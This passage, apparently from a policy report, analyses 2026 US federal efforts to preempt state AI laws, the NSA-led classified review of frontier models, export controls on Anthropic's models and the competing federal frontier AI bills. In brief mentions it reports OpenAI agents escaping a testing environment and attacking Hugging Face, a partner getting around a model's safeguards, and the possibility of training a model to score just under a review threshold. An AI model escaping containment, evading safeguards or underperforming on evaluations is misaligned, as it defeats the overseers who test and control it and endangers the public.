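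In an August filing, the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes realistic nude images from ordinary photographs (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI had sued on July 27, claiming that the ban restricted too much lawful speech. The law took effect on August 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

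The court refused to block the law, first in July and again on September 4. Its main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. It also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" in the state's favor. It did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

The Minnesota case shows that the administration was targeting more than discrimination law. It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about consumers and children, since such software can be used against both. But the case has no more to do with national security than the one in Colorado.

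### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC missed its March deadline and released a nine-page proposal on July 1. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved the proposal 2 to 0. They argued that a company may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers an AI system toward ideological aims, because customers expect the system to try to give accurate answers.

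The argument against state law builds on this claim. If a state makes a company change a model's truthful answers to serve the state's political aims, and the company does not tell its customers, then by obeying the state it deceives them, which federal law forbids. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's act as the example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

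According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company can avoid deception under the proposal by disclosing clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for. A company in Colorado could therefore comply with both governments by following state law and telling its customers so. That would make it harder to claim that nobody can obey both laws, though the FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

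The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF 2026). It argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the government a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. It also warned that the vague wording would let officials improperly pressure AI companies.

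The proposal was partly out of date when it appeared, because Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the center of the federal complaint, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. PPC Land reads the proposal as an attack on the revised act too. The case against the revised act would be harder to make, because telling people that software helped decide their application does not require changing the software's output.

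Frontier safety laws are almost entirely outside its scope. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks but does not dictate what a model should answer. The FTC also does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). A model would therefore not count as deceptive merely for refusing to help a hacker.

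### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, 2026, and had not appeared by June 22, according to WLF. The delay held up much of the rest of the order. Without the list, the department had not officially called any state law onerous, and the FCC's 90-day period had not begun. The notice on broadband money was also overdue.

States were still waiting to learn what they could do with that money. In a letter of June 11, published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), members of Congress complained that the department had not answered the questions they sent in August 2025. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had assured a Senate committee in February that states would keep the leftover funds. His department then repeatedly delayed the guidance, and it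 remained unclear how the department would apply Trump's condition.

ABC News reported in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state over an AI law. The article also reported no sign of court action, but it overlooked the Justice Department's role in Colorado. The record to that point shows a threat to withhold money but no case of it being withheld. A state with no AI laws was waiting for the same guidance as California, so the delay in the guidance was not a punishment for regulating AI.

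### Whether the order deterred other states

The order could have worked without any lawsuits if legislators had dropped their bills, and the Brennan Center thought its purpose was to intimidate them. Overall, it does not appear to have deterred them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. On December 1, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced similar findings by a trade association of technology companies, which has an interest in making state regulation look extensive.

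States also continued to legislate on frontier AI, with New York acting later that December and Illinois the following summer. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, told the Associated Press, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." The order did not visibly deter California either. Scripps News reported that the state sued OpenAI in November, almost a year after the order.

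A count of bills does not measure how many legislators weakened their bills or decided not to write one. ABC News found that states had retreated from broad proposals, such as holding developers responsible for bias, and were passing more specific ones. Some of that retreat began before the order, when governors vetoed or blocked bills they considered too hard on the industry. In early 2026, though, legislators could not have known whether a new AI law would make their state lose its broadband money, and the missing list prolonged that uncertainty.

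The three states with frontier laws all have Democratic governors, who lose little by defying Trump and may gain from it. A Republican governor has more reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House, and court records would not show a private request to drop a bill. So the order may have had its greatest effect in states that never passed a frontier law, where its effect is hardest to measure.

### Why the frontier laws escaped

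As of early December 2026, no federal lawsuit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois was publicly known. In October, AEI treated all three as enacted law. The absence of a suit is most significant in California, where SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and a challenge to either could still come, since xAI sued Minnesota only five days before that state's ban began.

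The administration's choice of cases also reveals less than it seems to, because xAI chose them first. Jung notes that the Justice Department depended on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would have more difficulty with a case it brought alone. SB 53 offered fewer opportunities to rely on a private plaintiff, since Anthropic had supported the bill and OpenAI asked California in August to make the law stronger. Federal lawyers may also have expected to lose, as LawAI expected them to.

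Even with these reservations, the pattern is evidence against the view that preemption serves national security. If officials believed that state rules on frontier models endangered the country, SB 53 should have been among their first targets. It was the only frontier law in force, and the White House had criticized it in a draft. Instead, they targeted rules about hiring software and fake nude images, which have no obvious connection to weapons, espionage or military use of AI.

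The deregulation account fits the evidence better. Colorado's law imposed duties on many businesses, while SB 53 affects a few large developers that were already publishing much of what it requires. An administration trying to cut the industry's costs could reasonably start with Colorado. But deregulation does not explain why Dhillon and the FTC concentrated on ideology, or why the FTC made a proposal under which companies could face federal action over how they steer their models' answers. Part of the campaign was an attempt to stop states from promoting political views that the administration opposed, a motive that neither account includes.

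A defender of the securitization claim can accept all of this, because security officials who wanted control of frontier models had little need to remove state laws first. The executive campaign against state laws therefore does not refute securitization, but if securitization happened, it happened some other way. The survival of SB 53 is also little evidence of how strong state oversight is, because federal officials never tested the law in court and the clause on disclosure would still let the Commerce Department put the law on a list.

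## Federal security review of frontier models

In 2026, federal officials gained influence over frontier models without displacing any state law. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, a leading role in judging which models are dangerous. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. These two actions are the best evidence that control of frontier AI is moving to security officials.

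### What the order provides

Much of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems against hackers who use AI. Its third section sets up the review of models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting CISA and White House advisers, the NSA director decides whether a model qualifies.

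The wording leaves some doubt about how much the director decides. Read literally, it has the director determine the threshold, and a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) describes a process in which the three agencies set the threshold and the director makes the final decision on each model. On all three readings, the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision on an important part of the process.

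The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. The government helps to choose these partners, which are outside organizations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on September 1, officials could have it from August 2.

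The order gives nobody the power to block a release. It says nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no penalty for developers that do not participate. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory through this order, because it relies on no statute that would allow it. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That is true of any model the agency can obtain for itself, such as one already on sale, but the order does not let the agency demand an unreleased model.

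The order never mentions CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. It lists CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only as one of the bodies to consult.

### An unpublished framework

The administration had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A White House official said the administration met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft beforehand, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through the text on August 4 with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed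 to the arrangement.

On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not yet released its framework for testing AI models. The framework was still unreleased on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether companies may still share those models with foreign governments.

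Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so the NSA may have less control in practice than the order suggests. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

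There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, explains that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the test could also train a model to score just under the threshold. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gives the security case for having a review, which is that new models can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help.

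These reasons do not justify hiding the framework. The order does not classify it, and the White House official who defended the secrecy treated it as unclassified, telling Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official did not say what harm publication would do, and a hostile government would learn very little from a definition of "trusted partner".

Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that previewed the framework, because they can plan a release around rules that their smaller competitors have not read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

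The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more concerned about errors, because if the NSA director both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside has the information and expertise to catch a mistake. The group proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The centers would not depend on money from AI developers, but they already work for the agencies whose judgment they would be checking, so they would be only partly independent.

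Hickok objects to the order on grounds of democratic control. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Regulators of drugs and vehicles, by contrast, use some mixture of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine.

### Whether companies can refuse

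The Commerce Department based its June 12 action against Anthropic on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, rather than on the order. It sent Anthropic a type of letter that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, with no public comment. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

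The government and Anthropic disagree about the danger. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if capabilities were the only concern.

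The legal basis was weak. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that answering a user's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives its weights or code. Regulators had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, according to DW.

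OpenAI's next release suggests that other companies noticed. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, after Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light". In mid-July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

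The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the White House's legislative plans in March but reached almost the same view in June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary system of preapproval. Critics with such different politics are unlikely to share a motive for exaggerating.

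Their description fits June and early July well. By Sacks's account, Anthropic lost its market for its two best models after refusing a request. OpenAI agreed to a request and was delayed by 13 days. A company that saw both cases would be reluctant to refuse the next request, whatever the order says about licensing. There is less evidence about the period after the administration finished the framework, and Google's experience was milder. It gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and Forlini reports no dispute.

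An informal system also leaves more room for favoritism than a licensing statute would. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving only one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened. Still, the Defense Department had been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". That dispute was about military contracts and gave the department no control over other customers. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as vindication, which made it harder to believe that officials had judged the models on technical grounds alone.

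### CAISI loses ground

CAISI, the federal government's civilian AI tester, did not survive the summer intact, although state laws did. In early May, it was adding to its testing agreements, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change from the White House's earlier push for innovation without guardrails. But the White House was already considering a plan, described in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

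On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The directive came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to a summary in Gizmodo. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he credited the center with showing the public how leading Chinese models compared with American ones.

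By August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was asking why the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and why the center had taken down documents about its testing agreements. Khanna (2026) relied on press reports for these claims and also criticized the lack of a permanent director. At least some of CAISI's work reached the public in 2026, including a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but that does not show that the center was free to publish what it learned about American models.

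These events matter more to the securitization claim than the survival of SB 53 does. CAISI and the NSA both test what models can do before public release. When CAISI stopped publishing and the NSA gained a classified role, federal oversight became more secret and less civilian, a shift that an observer looking only at state legislatures would have missed. The shift was incomplete, because the Treasury and CISA, which are also civilian bodies, helped design the new system.

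### Whether the review is an exceptional measure

The order is a weak securitizing move in the Copenhagen School's sense. It refers to "new national security considerations", and it opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Sacks's talk of a "cyber weapon" was stronger, but it concerned one model and came after the Commerce Department had acted.

It is also doubtful that any audience accepted a claim about survival. A vote in Congress would have been the clearest sign of acceptance, but Congress did not vote on the order. Budd and Khanna complained about the secrecy around CAISI, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework. The companies went along, but they may have done so because they feared an export order, not because they believed the country's survival was at stake.

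The measures differ in how exceptional they are. Voluntary testing is not exceptional, since AI companies had already agreed to give CAISI early access. A classified threshold goes further, though governments routinely classify information about their ability to detect cyberattacks. The June 12 letter comes closest to an exceptional measure. Officials imposed it without a hearing, on disputed facts, and gave no specific explanation of the danger. It did rest on an act of Congress, and it could be challenged in court. But if the critics of its legal basis are right, the department exceeded the powers Congress had given it and so clearly acted outside the normal rules.

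The order alone is therefore not a completed securitization under the 1998 definition, but together with the export controls and the pressure on OpenAI, it amounts to a partial one. For several weeks in the summer of 2026, executive officials citing national security decided when the public could use the most capable American models. They decided case by case, without declaring an emergency, which fits the wider theory of securitization through everyday practice better than the classical theory.

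### Federal review beside the state laws

| | Federal review | California, New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Classified benchmark and threshold; framework unpublished as of October 13 | Public rules and safety frameworks; confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Legal force | Voluntary on paper, with export controls in the background | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
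| Agencies | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Emergency agencies, a financial regulator and attorneys general |
| Risks | Cyber capabilities in the order; undefined "national security risks" in the reported framework | Cyberattacks, other serious crimes, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control |
| Public accountability | No required public report | Yearly public or legislative reports; enforcement in court |

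The federal system gives officials access to the model itself, which the state laws do not. An NSA expert can test whether the model can break into a computer, while a state official reads what the developer has written about it. However, the state laws cover more dangers. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never meet the order's threshold, although CAISI could still test it by agreement. The federal system also reportedly excludes open models. The state laws partly fill this gap because their definitions depend on computing power and revenue, so a large American developer that released an open model would still need a safety framework under California law.

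Federal review and state law mostly do not interfere with each other. The order does not preempt any state law, and it mentions state and local authorities only as possible users of cybersecurity tools, including covered models. No state law requires a company to release a model by a certain date, so a developer can delay a launch at the federal government's request without breaking state law.

Federal review and California's SB 53 overlap on cyberattacks, where a developer could have information it is not allowed to share. Suppose the NSA tells a company that its new model exceeds the classified threshold. Under SB 53, the company must publish a summary of its own catastrophic risk assessment when it releases the model. It can report its own tests and leave out the NSA's score, and California lets it redact material to protect national security. The company can obey both governments, but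 California's officials may know less than the NSA about the danger. The federal order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention the states. State officials may forward what they learn to the federal government.

Neither the federal framework nor California's SB 53 was well suited to detecting the summer's most serious known failure, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios described a framework in which companies would mostly submit models shortly before release, and the agents escaped before that stage. California officials read SB 53 as not requiring a report. Both systems relied on the developer to notice and control dangerous behavior during testing.

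The coexistence reading describes this arrangement accurately, but the federal and state systems are not becoming equally powerful. Illinois added another state disclosure law in July, but federal officials gained a practical say over releases, which none of the three state laws provides. Rasser blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating models. That explanation supports Winter and Bullock's warning about unprepared civilian institutions, although CAISI already existed and the White House chose to give it a smaller role.

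The two systems also avoid conflict because the states' powers are weak. If California's legislature adopted the plans that Governor Newsom's administration published in November, the state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately. Federal agencies might be relying on the same model, or might have given hospitals and banks early access to it to repair their software. A court would then have to decide whether federal law overrode the state's order, and the voluntary framework would be a poor basis for arguing that it did because no statute backs it.

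## Federal bills that would replace state frontier laws

The best evidence of preemption's purpose is what Congress would put in place of state law. The 2025 moratorium included no replacement, but four proposals from 2026 did. The White House sent Congress legislative recommendations on March 20. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23, they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Politico published a confidential draft by Anthropic on October 16. As of early December, Congress had passed none of them.

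| | White House, March 20 | Great American AI Act, June 4 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Anthropic draft, October 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on frontier developers | None specific to them | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protections | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, registration | Outside evaluations and security protocols, among others |
| Agency in charge | Existing regulators | CAISI | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
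| Power to stop a model | None | None in the sponsors' summary | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Federal court, if Commerce petitions |
| State laws it would displace | Laws on AI development, and others that unduly burden AI | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Much the same as FRONTIER, plus state orders suspending a model |

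### What developers would have to do

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require AI services to protect children, for example by checking ages, but it proposes no safety plans, audits or incident reports. It asks Congress to ensure that agencies in the "national security enterprise" have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do. Those agencies would plan for security concerns and consult developers.

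The June draft copied the main duties in the state laws. It also went beyond them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), by requiring large developers to hire "independent verification organizations", private bodies licensed by the government to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. An Illinois auditor checks only whether the company has met its duties.

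The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept this idea but applied it only to the biggest companies. It has three tiers:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
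- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws sets such a standard, so a company could satisfy all of them and still fail the federal assessment. The bill provides no method for weighing a useful product against a small chance of mass death, so the outcome would depend largely on the verifiers and the officials who license them.

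FRONTIER would also close the gap in incident reporting that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. It counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report its agents' escape. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, said that week that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

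Anthropic's draft bill would have outside evaluators periodically examine companies and their models. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He still prefers the draft to FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

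### Who could stop a model

All four proposals would leave regulation to civilian agencies, but the White House would not give those agencies any new power over frontier models. It also opposes creating a federal body to make AI rules. If Congress followed its advice and did no more, state oversight of model development would end, and the security agencies would be the only part of government with a specific assignment to understand frontier models.

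The June draft would have put CAISI in charge, working with the Defense Department, intelligence agencies and others. It would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million. The draft would have strengthened CAISI by statute while the White House was weakening it.

FRONTIER would give the routine work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violators would face penalties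 of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

The congressional commerce and judiciary committees would receive a copy of every order, unclassified as far as practicable, within three days. The bill does not list the armed services or intelligence committees as recipients.

The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law constrains federal security officials in this way. If officials used another statute to restrict a model on that ground, the company could sue to have the restriction declared unenforceable.

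The limit would not necessarily have prevented the export controls of June 2026. Officials could say that they were restricting a model to keep it from foreign nationals, not because a catastrophe was imminent. They could also ask a company to delay a release, as OpenAI said they did with GPT-5.6, without issuing any order. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The Commerce Department could therefore use FRONTIER to repeat the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models without a judge reviewing it, though it would have to give reasons and notify Congress.

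Anthropic's draft would give companies far more protection. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet thresholds like those in SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

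Hashim attributes this to a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. Requiring a judge's approval would strongly protect against arbitrary security measures, but it would also slow the government down when a model really was dangerous.

### The reach of preemption

The White House says states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". Its legislative framework would also stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models to commit crimes. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes preempting state regulation as the framework's underlying goal. The framework would remove state safety duties without creating federal ones, which fits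 the deregulation account better than the White House's security rationale. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, adds that the White House spent months dismissing national security risks from AI while it tried to preempt state safety laws.

The June draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. It would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Neither law concerns catastrophic risk. The draft offered only voluntary federal standards for watermarks.

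FRONTIER is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California could argue from the word "new" that the duties it already imposes would survive, although the sponsors plainly intended otherwise.

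The bill's savings clauses, which list what preemption leaves alone, protect four kinds of state law:

- **General laws that do not target AI developers.** California could continue its unfair competition suit against OpenAI, though perhaps not any part that relied on SB 53's disclosure duties.
- **Rules for people and businesses that use AI.** A state could regulate an employer's hiring software, as long as it imposed no duties on the developer about training, evaluating or releasing the model.
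- **Laws protecting minors from AI.** These can cover sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls.
- **Rules for a state government's own purchases and use of AI.**

Some powers over frontier developers also appear to fall outside the three preempted areas. FRONTIER has no whistleblower provisions, so those in California and Illinois would probably survive. The bill does not expressly forbid states from shutting down a dangerous model either. If California adopted the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's administration proposed in November, a company challenging it would have to argue that it conflicted with the federal system. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

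In another respect, FRONTIER may reach too far. ARI warned that courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The bill's text supports this concern, because the clause covers every AI developer, not just frontier developers, and the definition of incident reporting begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If a state required a maker of medical AI software to report dangerous errors, FRONTIER might preempt that law even though it imposes no duties on the company.

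### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the three-year bar. Her office replied that states would keep their laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and consumer privacy. Their attorneys general could also receive developers' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

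The draft left most consumer law alone, but its ban on state regulation of AI development was broader than its federal safety rules. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than no bill because of the preemption.

The July bill addressed part of this criticism by narrowing preemption to the three areas. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that advice from researchers and civil society had improved the bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the sponsors removed the three-year limit, so Congress would have to pass another law to give the states their powers back.

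ARI also objects that preemption would begin at once, while the new federal system would take years to set up. If the bill had become law on March 1, 2027, companies could have stopped following SB 53 that day. Commerce would have had until August 28 to create a channel for incident reports, so for up to six months a developer might not have had to send routine incident reports to any government. Large developers would have had until March 1, 2028, to publish their federal frameworks, and licensed verifiers would have come later still. The sponsors could fix this by delaying preemption until each federal duty takes effect.

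Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, defended the bill, saying it was "not perfect" but could pass. He called the situation "a four-alarm fire". In their statements that day, the six sponsors mainly argued for protecting the public and giving companies one set of rules. None of them used the words "national security", though Houchin mentioned staying ahead of adversaries.

Anthropic told Politico that its draft contained "sensible policies". Safety advocates mostly disagreed. Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nat Purser of the group AVERI said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

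### A federal floor and Illinois's audits

On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the bill's requirements from a maximum to a minimum, so that the state frontier laws would remain in force where they were stricter. By the end of the month, the sponsors were rewriting the bill to make that change.

Illinois's yearly audit shows how much would change.

| Federal rule | What happens to Illinois's audit |
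|---|---|
| White House framework | Illinois probably loses it, with no federal audit in its place |
| June draft | Illinois loses it for three years, and federal audits replace it |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Illinois loses it, and a narrower federal audit replaces it |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Illinois keeps it where it goes further than the federal audit |
| Anthropic draft | Illinois loses it, and companies hire evaluators who can certify themselves |

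Illinois would require a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years to hire an auditor, because its revenue is above $500 million. FRONTIER would not require an audit, because the company's AI spending is below $1 billion. The ceiling in the July bill would therefore exempt the company from audits altogether, since it bans state audit rules even for developers that have no federal audit duty. If the bill set a floor instead, the company would still need the Illinois audit.

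For a bigger company, the two audits would largely overlap. An auditor under FRONTIER checks whether the company has followed its safety framework. An auditor under the Illinois law also checks the company's transparency reports and whether its statements are truthful. If the federal law set a floor, the company could probably hire one firm for both audits and have it add a section for Illinois. If the federal law set a ceiling, Illinois could not require the additional checks, but its attorney general could ask for the redacted federal audit.

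Even if federal law set only minimum requirements, Illinois officials might use SB 315's option to accept an equivalent federal standard. But the decision would be theirs, and they could reverse it if federal oversight weakened.

Free-market critics oppose a federal floor that states could exceed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a Cato Institute paper on Senator Cantwell's frontier AI framework, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it preempts the states. The Illinois case gives this argument limited support. Under a floor, companies would still face more than one set of rules, but a company that already met the federal standard would have only modest extra work. That could change if states adopted stricter rules on how to train models.

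### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on FRONTIER after July 23, when the House sent it to committee. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3 unless both houses pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1.

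The elections make a ceiling less likely. Many House Democrats opposed one in June, and their party will now decide which bills reach a vote. Cantwell, who led the Democratic opposition to the moratorium in the Senate, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. But Trump can veto a bill that sets a floor, and his administration has asked Congress to keep states out of AI development. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The state laws will probably stand until one side concedes.

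### Where oversight would go

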